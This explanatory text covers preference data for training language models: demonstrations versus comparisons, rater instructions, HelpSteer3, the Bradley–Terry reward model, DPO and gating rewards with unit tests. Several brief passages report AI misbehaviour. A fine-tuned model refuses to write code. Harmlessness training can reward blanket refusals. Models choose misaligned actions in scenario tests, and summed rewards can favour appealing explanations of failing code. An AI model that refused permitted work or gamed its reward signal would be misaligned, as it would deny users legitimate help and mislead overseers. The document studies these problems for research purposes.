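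DITTO's success also seems to conflict with the proof by Swamy and colleagues that pairing demonstrations with a model's own attempts adds nothing to SFT. But their proof concerns a variant of SPIN, and DITTO differs from SPIN in several ways. For example, DITTO always measures the model's drift from the same starting point. When Shaikh and colleagues moved that point each round, as SPIN does, the win rate fell from 70.1% to 45.8%.

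The method can also damage other abilities. Some of the models refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers fixed this by turning off the personal adjustments for unrelated requests.

The best-known case for curation in general-purpose assistants is *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, with no comparisons. They took 750 examples from online forums and wrote or edited the other 250 themselves. They selected highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, then used a program to remove those that were too short, too long or written in the first person. They chose the Reddit examples by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes.

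Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or had no clear preference in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. These models also differed in their pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of curation. In a more controlled test with a smaller model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding examples without making them better or more varied had little effect.

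Zhou and colleagues argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment mainly teaches it which style to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Later work supports part of it:

- *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that improvements in style and format level off after about 100 examples, but that reasoning keeps improving with more. Performance follows a power law, so each further gain takes increasingly more data.
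- *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that superficial changes are enough to make a model safer and less toxic, but not to close the gap on tasks that depend more on knowledge.
- *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model. Just 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text, raised one model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 72.2%. None of the pretrained models in the study had scored above 29.6%.

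The 2026 result suggests that the model already had much of the ability, but it does not show how much human work is needed to find the right few thousand bits.

Careful selection may also matter less than LIMA suggested. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. Models trained on them consistently beat models trained on LIMA's hand-picked set, as judged by two language models. Such judges tend to favour long answers, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a hand-curated set should beat a cheap rule like this before anyone pays for it.

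### Pretraining data is too large to curate by hand

LIMA's training set contains about 750,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. One person reading at ordinary speed could finish it in about a week of full-time work. Pretraining corpora are much larger. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts from a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens, which would take the same reader nearly 29,000 years. Curating a corpus like this means deciding on rules and then training programs to apply them.

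People sometimes provide the labels for testing those programs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how volunteers on the Apertus language-model project labelled a representative sample of a large fine-tuning dataset. The team used these labels to choose and calibrate a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, which then labelled the whole dataset. In other projects, models supply even the initial labels. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used language models to score documents for safety, then trained classifiers on those scores to label the rest of the corpus.

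Filtering data can take little computation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a list of blocked terms to flag documents, then a classifier to review the flagged ones. Together, these steps added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, an audit of 975 documents the classifier had rated severely harmful found that only 2.7% were severely harmful and 61% were harmless. The false alarms included safety data sheets and source code. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it can't show how much harmful material the classifier missed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that classifiers are especially hard to get right for information with both harmful and legitimate uses.

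The value of filtering may also depend on the size of the training run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that models trained on raw web text will eventually outperform those trained on filtered text, though for some filters this would take around 10³⁰ operations. According to the paper, filtering will remain important when computation is limited. Its results concern general performance, not whether a model behaves well.

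Adding text can change behaviour more than removing it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in fictional scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Using a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Keeping that text but adding documents that showed AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the total, reduced it to 9%. Some of the benefit survived later fine-tuning. This approach needed no learned classifier, but it was hardly hand curation, since language models wrote 14.9 million documents for the study.

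A small amount of fine-tuning data can undo such effects. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions that fitted both the charter and a policy of maximizing profit. When the charter and the policy later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

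People could write or check 164 examples in a few days, so hand curation can have a large effect in fine-tuning, even though it is impossible for the pretraining corpus. A few careless examples could also do considerable damage.

### Spending $10,000

Suppose a team has $10,000 to improve a pretrained model with about 8 billion parameters at everyday tasks. The first four plans below use the published prices of $1.00 per written example, which is the upper estimate, and $0.67 per comparison. The fourth assumes that only 44% of comparisons are usable, as with the crowdworkers' labels in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*

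| Plan | Demonstrations | Usable comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10,000 | 0 |
| Comparisons only | 0 | 14,900 |
| About a quarter demonstrations | 3,300 | 10,000 |
| The same purchase, with waste | 3,300 | 4,400 |
| 1,000 carefully made demonstrations at $10 each | 1,000 | 0 |

Raghavendra and colleagues' results support the third plan, which provides more than enough demonstrations to teach the format and enough comparisons to be useful. Even with its waste, the fourth plan would give the team thousands of each. The comparisons-only plan is the riskiest because a pretrained model may not yet answer in the right style. It would also buy far fewer comparisons at Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 each. The total would be about 7,700, only slightly more than Qwen2.5 7B needed to return to its starting level in their summary experiment.

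The last plan makes sense if quality matters more than quantity. Ten dollars pays a biologist with a PhD for 8 to 10 minutes, which may be enough time to choose and edit a good answer but is often too little to write one.

Most of the money is better spent on demonstrations if the budget covers fewer than about 1,000 items, or if the goal is to match one person's style. Demonstrations are also safer for a team that isn't ready to use comparisons before they become outdated. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that SFT is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but reliable grading is hard. It is better to spend more on comparisons when the model already knows the format, the budget covers several thousand items, and raters can judge quickly and accurately. The case for comparisons is even stronger if the team can keep collecting judgements of the latest model's outputs.

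The coding assistant is harder to budget for because its raters have to understand code. At $100 an hour, $10,000 buys 100 hours of a programmer's time. If a good demonstration, in this case a written explanation, takes 15 minutes and a comparison takes five, the programmer could produce 400 demonstrations or 1,200 comparisons. Both totals are close to or below the level at which demonstrations alone did best in the experiments. However, a demonstration here costs three times as much as a comparison, which favours comparisons.

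A cautious plan would be to write 100 explanations first, which would take 25 hours, and then look at what the assistant still gets wrong. If its explanations are badly organized, more examples may help. If they are clear but don't mention its guess about noon bookings, the remaining 75 hours would be better spent on comparisons.

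## Collecting the judgements

A programmer with 75 hours for judging explanations can use them in several ways. Choosing the better of two explanations takes a few minutes, while writing out what is wrong with one takes longer but also identifies the fault. The team should decide on the form of judgement first, because it affects the instructions, the choice of raters and how much data the team can collect.

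### What to ask raters for

| Form | What it records | Effort for the rater | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two outputs is better | Read both, make one choice | Overall quality that is hard to define |
| Graded comparison | Which is better, and by how much | The same, plus judging the size of the gap | Raters share a clear idea of each step |
| Score | How good one output is on a fixed scale | Read one output, apply the scale consistently | Checking whether outputs are good enough |
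| Thumbs up or down | Whether one output was acceptable | One click | Ordinary users of a finished product |
| Marked passages | Where an output goes right or wrong | Close reading of every sentence | Long outputs with isolated errors |
| Written critique | What is wrong and why | A paragraph of writing | Finding faults the team has not thought of |
| Edit | What a better version looks like | Partial rewriting | Outputs that are nearly right |

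Lambert reports that teams usually train on comparisons and keep scores as extra information. Scores are hard to compare between raters because raters use the scale differently. Suppose one programmer gives two explanations 6 and 5 out of 7, while a stricter colleague gives them 4 and 3. They agree about which is better, but the stricter programmer scores the better explanation lower than the other scores the worse one. A comparison records only which explanation is better. Both answers in a comparison also respond to the same request, so a good answer to a hard request is not judged against an average answer to an easy one.

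Scores are still useful, because the preferred reply in a comparison may be a poor one. Ouyang and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement for InstructGPT. Raters gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the replies, and could mark ties.

Counting bits gives a rough measure of how much the pairs from one ranking overlap. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. Nine replies can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so a full ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 unrelated comparisons could carry.

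A thumbs up or down also gives at most one bit of information, but the user only has to read one reply. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation can train a policy directly on these labels. But a thumbs down on the coding assistant's reply could mean that the code failed, the explanation was confusing or the user was in a hurry.

### Eight points reduced to one bit

Raters can also record how strongly they prefer an output. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early work at Anthropic in which crowdworkers marked each preference on an eight-point scale with no middle point. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences, 4 and 5, and gave the rest equal weight, treating 1, 2 or 3 as "A is better" and 6, 7 or 8 as "B is better".

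An answer on an eight-point scale can carry up to three bits, and recording only which explanation the rater preferred leaves at most one. Suppose a programmer answers 1 when only explanation A admits the guess about noon, and 3 when A is merely phrased better. Both answers are recorded as a preference for A, so the record doesn't show that admitting the guess mattered more than phrasing. With enough comparisons, the reward model can recover some of the difference, because raters tend to agree more often about large gaps than small ones.

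The strength of a preference can also be misleading. HelpSteer3, an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, records preferences on a six-step scale from −3 to 3, with no zero, and has an extra option for pairs in which neither reply is valid. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, found that judgements from one vendor, Scale AI, clustered around "better", while those from another, Translated, clustered around no difference after the team averaged several raters' answers. They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements. Translated's raters also worked on different prompts, which may have been easier and produced more similar replies. If the difference comes from the vendors' habits, a 2 from one vendor does not mean the same as a 2 from the other, and graded comparisons have the same problem as scores.

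The team still used the preference strengths to train its reward models, with a formula that had worked better in its earlier research than treating all preferences alike. Recording the strength takes little effort, and a team can discard it later. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that the number of steps on the scale and the option of a tie both change the data, so a team should not alter them halfway through.

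### Critiques and edits

When annotators choose between two long replies, their choice does not show which sentence decided it. Marked passages and critiques do show this, but according to Lambert they are harder to collect, and teams don't often use them extensively.

For *HelpSteer3*, one of the larger efforts to collect human feedback, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to write 50 to 250 words on how helpful each reply was. A separate group then edited some of the replies to fix the faults the raters had described. Critiques of coding replies were the longest, averaging 519 characters compared with 438 overall, because raters could point to concrete problems in the code. Editors made the coding replies 782 characters longer on average, probably by adding comments, explanations and unusual cases the original had missed.

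Editing suited only replies of middling quality, because perfect replies needed no changes and unhelpful ones needed rewriting from scratch. Early in the project, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they personally disliked. These bad edits shortened replies by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same replies barely changed the length. The researchers suspect that editors found deleting text easier than writing it.

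A good edit can serve as both a demonstration and the winner of a comparison with the original. But when the researchers trained a model to imitate the editors, it often copied the original reply unchanged, perhaps because most edited replies began with the same words as the originals.

For the coding assistant, critiques would be most useful at the start. If programmers write a paragraph about each of the first 50 pairs, the team can see which faults they notice or miss. The team can then write better instructions and switch to comparisons.

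### Writing the instructions

Raters need to know what to do when a reply is better in one way and worse in another. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT's raters to consider three qualities. A helpful reply follows the user's intention, even if the user phrased the request badly. A truthful reply does not invent facts or accept a false premise. A harmless reply does not injure, insult or endanger anyone.

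In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. Raters were to favour the more helpful reply only if it met three conditions:

- it was much more helpful than the other;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task was not in a high-stakes area, such as medical or legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

For borderline cases, raters asked themselves which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

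The raters who produced the training data had instead put helpfulness first. Putting the other two criteria first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Ouyang and colleagues were concerned that it might then refuse innocuous ones, and they thought the right level of caution depended on the application. The reward model therefore learned from judgements that could favour a helpful answer to a dangerous request, although raters in the final evaluation would mark that answer down.

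The researchers also revised their questions during the project. They first asked whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but raters had to speculate about how somebody might use the reply. The researchers replaced this question with more specific ones, such as whether the reply contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers much more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data from many conversations would be as valuable as a smaller, carefully checked set. They told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links, even though they could have checked a link with one click.

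The HelpSteer3 instructions are far more detailed. Raters should put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and weigh the effect of errors instead of counting them. If a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a reply that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets only the team wrong. Length should normally matter only when two replies are otherwise equal, but about a third of the raters' written reasons used words associated with length. Some of those pairs may have been ties, but raters may also have considered length when they weren't supposed to.

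The instructions given to raters can noticeably affect the reward model. HelpSteer3 raters who compared coding replies considered the code's comments and style as well as its correctness. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons alone and tested it on JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired replies in which one is correct and the other is not. On the coding pairs, it chose the correct reply 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers think this may be because their instructions didn't match what the benchmark tests. The model's weakness at judging correctness would matter less for a coding assistant whose code also has to pass unit tests.

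Instructions for judging the assistant's explanations could be quite short:

> The code in both replies has passed the same tests. Read it, then judge only the explanations. Prefer the explanation that admits a guess the user needs to know about, such as whether a booking that ends at noon overlaps one that starts at noon when the request doesn't say. Give no credit for general warnings such as "this code may contain errors", or for doubts about something the request makes clear. If both are equally candid, prefer the one a colleague could follow on a first reading. Put clarity first only if the more candid explanation is so confusing that the user would miss the warning. Do not reward length. Mark a tie if you cannot choose, and skip the pair if you cannot tell what the code does.

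Candour comes first here because a user can ask for another explanation if the first is confusing, but has no reason to ask about a guess they don't know was made. The fourth rule makes the same kind of exception as the InstructGPT evaluations. The team should also count the skipped pairs, since many skips would suggest that the raters need more expertise or time.

### Choosing raters and prompts

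Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies. Users know what they wanted, but they often ask an assistant because they do not know the answer, so they may miss its errors. They may also favour a reply that agrees with an opinion they stated in the prompt. Paid raters who did not write the prompt avoid this bias but have to guess what the user meant.

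Bai and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, about 20 of whom produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep mainly by reading the workers' conversations with the model, which was easier than checking their choices. They assumed that people who wrote well and asked interesting questions would also judge well. This may have been too optimistic, since crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of a sample.

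Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates more directly, by having them rank replies, flag sensitive text and write answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They also asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they could judge offensive speech, because they wanted a team that covered many areas.

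HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. They needed a relevant degree to judge science replies, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge replies in other languages. For the coding assistant, experienced programmers are the right people to judge candour because they can find the hidden guesses, but they may judge clarity poorly if most of the users are beginners.

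The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of raters, since a reward model learns little about kinds of requests missing from its training data. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, customers seldom sent GPT-3 direct instructions, so contractors wrote the first prompts. Customers later supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model. The team removed near-duplicates and accepted at most 200 prompts from each customer, which kept a few heavy users from dominating the data. It also split the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training set and the test set.

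The coding assistant's team should include many vague requests. If a request already specifies what to do when one booking ends at noon and another starts at noon, the assistant doesn't have to guess, so neither explanation can show whether it admits its guesses.

HelpSteer3 leaves some areas out on purpose. Raters skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, for example, so a company building a medical assistant would have to collect its own judgements.

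### How the interface steers a conversation

In Bai and colleagues' interface, a crowdworker chatted with the assistant and saw two possible replies at every turn. The conversation continued from the reply they chose, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

This worked well when crowdworkers asked for ordinary help. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply each time, so that the researchers could see how far the model would go. Because each conversation continued from the worse reply, the data contained little about how a good assistant would handle a harmful request after the first turn. A model trained on such data can get a high score for harmlessness by refusing to answer, without learning to explain what is wrong with the request or talk the user out of it.

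Bai and colleagues recommended that others collect the better reply instead. They had tried something similar in an early version, but crowdworkers sometimes became confused when they had to provoke harmful replies and also choose the least harmful one. A clearer design might have one person write the provocation and another judge the replies.

### Fresh comparisons every week

According to the Llama 2 paper, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on the outputs of a newer policy. For example, a reward model that has learned only to tell muddled explanations from clear ones may not detect which clear explanation is misleading. On-policy data, meaning judgements of outputs from the model in training or a recent version of it, helps to prevent this. In the rest of reinforcement learning, the term is stricter and means data from the policy exactly as it stands at each update.

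Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness data in three stages, each with better replies than the last:

| Source of replies | Comparisons | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assistant, before RLHF | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several replies, usually 16, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with RLHF and replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 67% |

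The last stage took about five weeks. In each round, the researchers trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its replies. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on all of them, and used those models to train new policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies less varied, so they gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

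The accuracy figures come from testing the final reward model on comparisons it had not trained on. Accuracy falls from stage to stage because good replies are harder to tell apart, so a fall alone is not evidence that raters have become careless.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds, but these had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two more policies with identical settings and the same number of comparisons. One used only the 44,000 comparisons from the first stage, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on data from all three.

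This is good evidence for collecting judgements of better outputs, but it doesn't show that the weekly schedule was necessary. A third of the mixture came from the second stage, in which the underlying assistant had not changed. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have favoured the later data.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, leaked documents revealed how OpenAI collects some of its judgements. According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), the company is hiring hundreds of contractors to work with real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation. The contractor summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several replies.

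Raters have to guess what a user meant. Writing the summary makes them commit to an interpretation before they rate anything, so a reviewer can later see whether a strange rating came from misreading the request. The critiques add reasons that a rating alone leaves out. Under one of the guides, replies should be accurate, helpful and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors also work on making ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

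The objection to having contractors read users' conversations is that many users probably do not expect a stranger to see them. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, and in some of the prompts that Cox saw, users asked it to keep the content private. Contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which can include where the user lives.

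OpenAI replied that a version of its Privacy Filter model removes personal information before contractors see a conversation. The company acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through, and it warns in its description of the filter that the model can miss unusual identifiers. Contractors have instructions to escalate any personal information they find. Removing names may not be enough, because people can recognize someone they know from a detailed account of a divorce or an illness.

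Consent is a separate issue. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and it pointed to a help page only after the article appeared. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, argues that European law requires more disclosure. In September 2025, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. The ruling came from a different case, and applying it to OpenAI is Constantin's interpretation.

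Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review, and Constantin reports that this covers only users who have switched on the relevant setting. Google's Gemini shows a notice that people review some saved chats. OpenAI was more direct with InstructGPT's early customers. Whenever they switched to one of the models, they saw an alert that their prompts could be used for training.

### What HelpSteer3 does differently

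HelpSteer3 gets realistic prompts with less risk to privacy. Its coding and multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, and the rest come from WildChat, a similar collection. Raters skip any task that contains personal details. But these prompts are older, and people who publish their conversations may not ask the same things as people who expect privacy.

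The comparisons are also off-policy for anyone who downloads them, because the replies come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. A team can use the data to start training a reward model but will still need judgements of its own model's outputs.

The project's main strength is its quality control. Three to five people judged each pair independently and gave a short reason for their choice. They could search the web but not use a chatbot. Wang and colleagues then filtered the results:

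1. They removed a pair if even one rater had marked both replies as invalid.
2. They kept the three judgements closest to one another.
3. They removed the pair if those three still differed by more than two points.
4. They averaged the three and rounded the result to a whole number.

This left 40,476 pairs. The team did not train reward models on those with an average of zero. More data did not always help. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct replies over subtly wrong ones, training on all the subsets gave 78.5% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the 8,063 multilingual pairs alone.

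The filter can also remove judgements that should be kept. Suppose five programmers compare two of the coding assistant's explanations and answer 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The filter keeps the first three answers and records a 2. If the other two programmers misread the code, removing their answers corrects a mistake. But if they were the only ones to notice that the winning explanation hides a guess about noon bookings, the filter has removed the two most useful answers. The team should read the minority's reasons before deleting their judgements.

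## Turning judgements into a reward and joining it to coded tests

Once the team has filtered its comparisons, it can train a reward model on them. Most teams use the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts how often people will choose one item over another.

### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model gives each output a hidden strength p, which is always positive. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

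P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If A has a strength of 6 and B has a strength of 3, raters should choose A two times out of three. A neural network can produce an unrestricted number more easily than one that has to stay positive, so developers write each strength as e^r and call r the reward. Lambert works through the algebra, which ends in a simple form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

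Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 between the rewards gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%.

The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which turns its internal representation of the prompt and reply into a single number. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

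Suppose the reward model gives explanation A a reward of 1.2 and explanation B a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will prefer A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. A model that had learned nothing and always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

The loss also discourages overconfidence. If raters choose A 69% of the time, a prediction of 69% has an average loss of 0.62, while a prediction of 95% has an average loss of 0.96. Each judgement changes the gap in proportion to how unexpected it was. When the prediction is 69%, a choice of A raises the gap with a weight of 0.31, and a choice of B lowers it with a weight of 0.69. These changes cancel out on average if raters choose A 69% of the time, so training settles there. Lambert notes that most teams go through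 the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

### A reward of zero means nothing

The loss depends only on the gap between two rewards. If the model added 10 to every reward, A would get 11.2 and B would get 10.4, and every prediction would stay the same. The sign of a reward therefore does not show whether an explanation is good or bad.

Raters compare replies to the same prompt, so the reward model could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and still fit the comparisons equally well. Two muddled explanations of a hard function might score 3 and 2, while two excellent explanations of an easy one score −1 and −2. In practice, the same network scores every prompt, which probably keeps the rewards roughly in line, but the comparisons don't guarantee this. However, a gap of 0.8 between two replies to the same prompt always means predicted odds of about 2.2 to 1 that a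 rater will prefer the higher-scoring one.

The learned reward has no fixed zero, which is harmless as long as training only compares replies to the same prompt. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to a prompt and measures each reward against the group's average, so a constant added to all the rewards cancels out. The lack of a fixed zero becomes a problem when developers combine the learned reward with a coded test, whose 0 and 1 have fixed meanings.

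### What the model assumes about people

Lambert describes Bradley–Terry as a useful approximation that often works well. It simplifies people's judgements in at least three ways.

The model assumes that one number per output is enough to predict every choice. If raters prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, it predicts that they will prefer A to C 83% of the time. But raters might prefer A to B because it is more candid, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. If these preferences are equally strong, the model's best fit gives all three outputs the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair.

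The model also assumes that all raters share the same scale. Seven raters who split four to three may all have found the choice difficult, or they may form two groups with firm, opposing views. The model treats both cases as a close call.

Finally, it assumes that mistakes become very rare as the gap grows. With a gap of 5, it predicts that raters will choose the better output 99.3% of the time. A single misclick then has a loss of 5.0, more than four times the loss from the disagreement over A and B. Christiano and colleagues limit this effect by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This keeps the predicted probability of either choice above 5%, so no judgement can have a loss above 3.0.

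### How far to follow the reward

The policy then trains to earn a high learned reward without moving too far from where it started. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is a reply from the policy, E is the average over replies, and π_ref is the starting policy, usually the model after SFT. The second term is the KL penalty, in which β sets the price of moving away from π_ref, towards outputs on which the reward model is less reliable.

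*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best policy for this objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each reply's starting probability grows or shrinks according to its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the best policy because writing r as β log e^(r/β) and combining it with the penalty turns the objective into −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

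Suppose the assistant at first writes the candid explanation A 10% of the time and the smoother explanation B 90% of the time, and their rewards are still 1.2 and 0.4.

| β | Share of A after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% |

Depending on the penalty, the same rewards can shift the model slightly towards a preferred reply or make it switch to that reply almost completely. No reward can raise the probability of a reply that starts at zero, which is one reason to teach the basic style with demonstrations first.

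Some developers leave out the KL penalty when their rewards are harder to exploit. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes removing it to speed up improvement during training on reasoning problems, where the reward depended only on whether an answer was right.

### Training without a reward model

DPO comes from rearranging the formula for the best policy. Solving it for the reward gives

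r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

So any policy implies a set of rewards, namely those for which it would be the best policy. Z(x) is very hard to calculate, because it involves every possible reply. But both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and disappears from the gap. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

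loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

At the start, π equals π_ref, so the policy implies a 50% preference for every pair. With β at 0.1, the policy has to raise the odds of the chosen reply against the rejected one about 3,000-fold to imply a 69% preference. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in a 200-token explanation, making each token about 4% more likely would be enough.

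*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it performed as well as existing RLHF algorithms or better, with almost no tuning. The paper did not settle whether a DPO policy handles unfamiliar outputs as well as one trained on an explicit reward. In later experiments on summaries, Swamy and colleagues got better results with the explicit reward model. Lambert also observes that reinforcement learning keeps winning out over simpler methods, although he finds its advantage hard to quantify.

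Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses the same implied reward, but each reply needs only a thumbs up or down. Because there is no second reply to cancel the unknown constant, KTO needs its own zero point, and it uses an estimate of how far the policy has moved on average from its starting point. A thumbs up trains the policy to raise the reply's implied reward above that zero point, and a thumbs down trains it to push the reward below. The logistic function weakens this effect when the implied reward is already far from the zero point. Developers can weight the two labels differently, which helps when users click one far more often. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

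DPO and KTO have no separate reward that developers could add a test score to. Developers can still use the tests to build the training data, for example by pairing a reply that passes with one that fails and marking the passing reply as the winner.

### Sums and gates

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making a task checkable by a program wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run.

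Adding the coding assistant's unit-test score to the learned reward for its explanations can rank failing code above passing code. Suppose one reply has failing code and an appealing explanation, with a test score of 0 and a learned reward of 2.5. Another has passing code and a plain explanation, with a test score of 1 and a learned reward of 0.5. The failing reply totals 2.5 and the passing reply 1.5, so training would reinforce appealing explanations of broken code. The table adds a third reply, which has passing code but a weak explanation.

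| Rule | Fails, 2.5 | Passes, 0.5 | Passes, −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Sum with the test counted three times | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Gate: test × learned reward | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gate: test × σ(learned reward) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Counting the test three times fixes this example, but a failing reply with a learned reward of 4 would win again. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition. If the test has weight α and the learned reward has weight 1 − α, passing replies always rank above failing ones only when α is greater than (1 − α) times the full range of the learned reward. For a learned reward between 0 and 1, any α above 0.5 is enough. A standard reward model has no fixed range, so no weight guarantees this ranking.

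A gate gives no reward when the test fails, so a reply's charm can't make up for being wrong. But in the simple version in the third row, the passing reply with a weak explanation scores below the failing one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right in the Right Way* that the second factor in such a product must never be negative, or the policy can lose reward by being correct. In the fourth row, the logistic function prevents this by squeezing the learned reward between 0 and 1.

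The result still depends on where the reward model's scale has its zero. If the model added 10 to every reward, all passing replies would score almost exactly 1, and the quality of the explanation would barely affect the score. One solution is to subtract the reward of a fixed reference explanation for the same prompt. Squeezing the difference then gives the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the new explanation to the reference.

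### What happened when researchers compared them

Pronesti and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by ranking replies. Their method, G3PO, puts every passing reply above every failing one and uses the learned score only to order replies with the same test result. It then converts the ranks into evenly spaced training signals, from 2 for the best reply to −2 for the worst, so adding a constant to the learned scores does not change the signals. The three replies in the table would get −2, 2 and 0.

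The experiment involved training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and testing it on seven benchmarks. The learned score came from a model that judges reasoning steps, so the experiment did not test human preferences about style.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 37.4% |
| Sum, 20% weight on correctness | 36.0% |
| Sum, 50% weight on correctness | 37.5% |
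| Sum, 80% weight on correctness | 39.5% |
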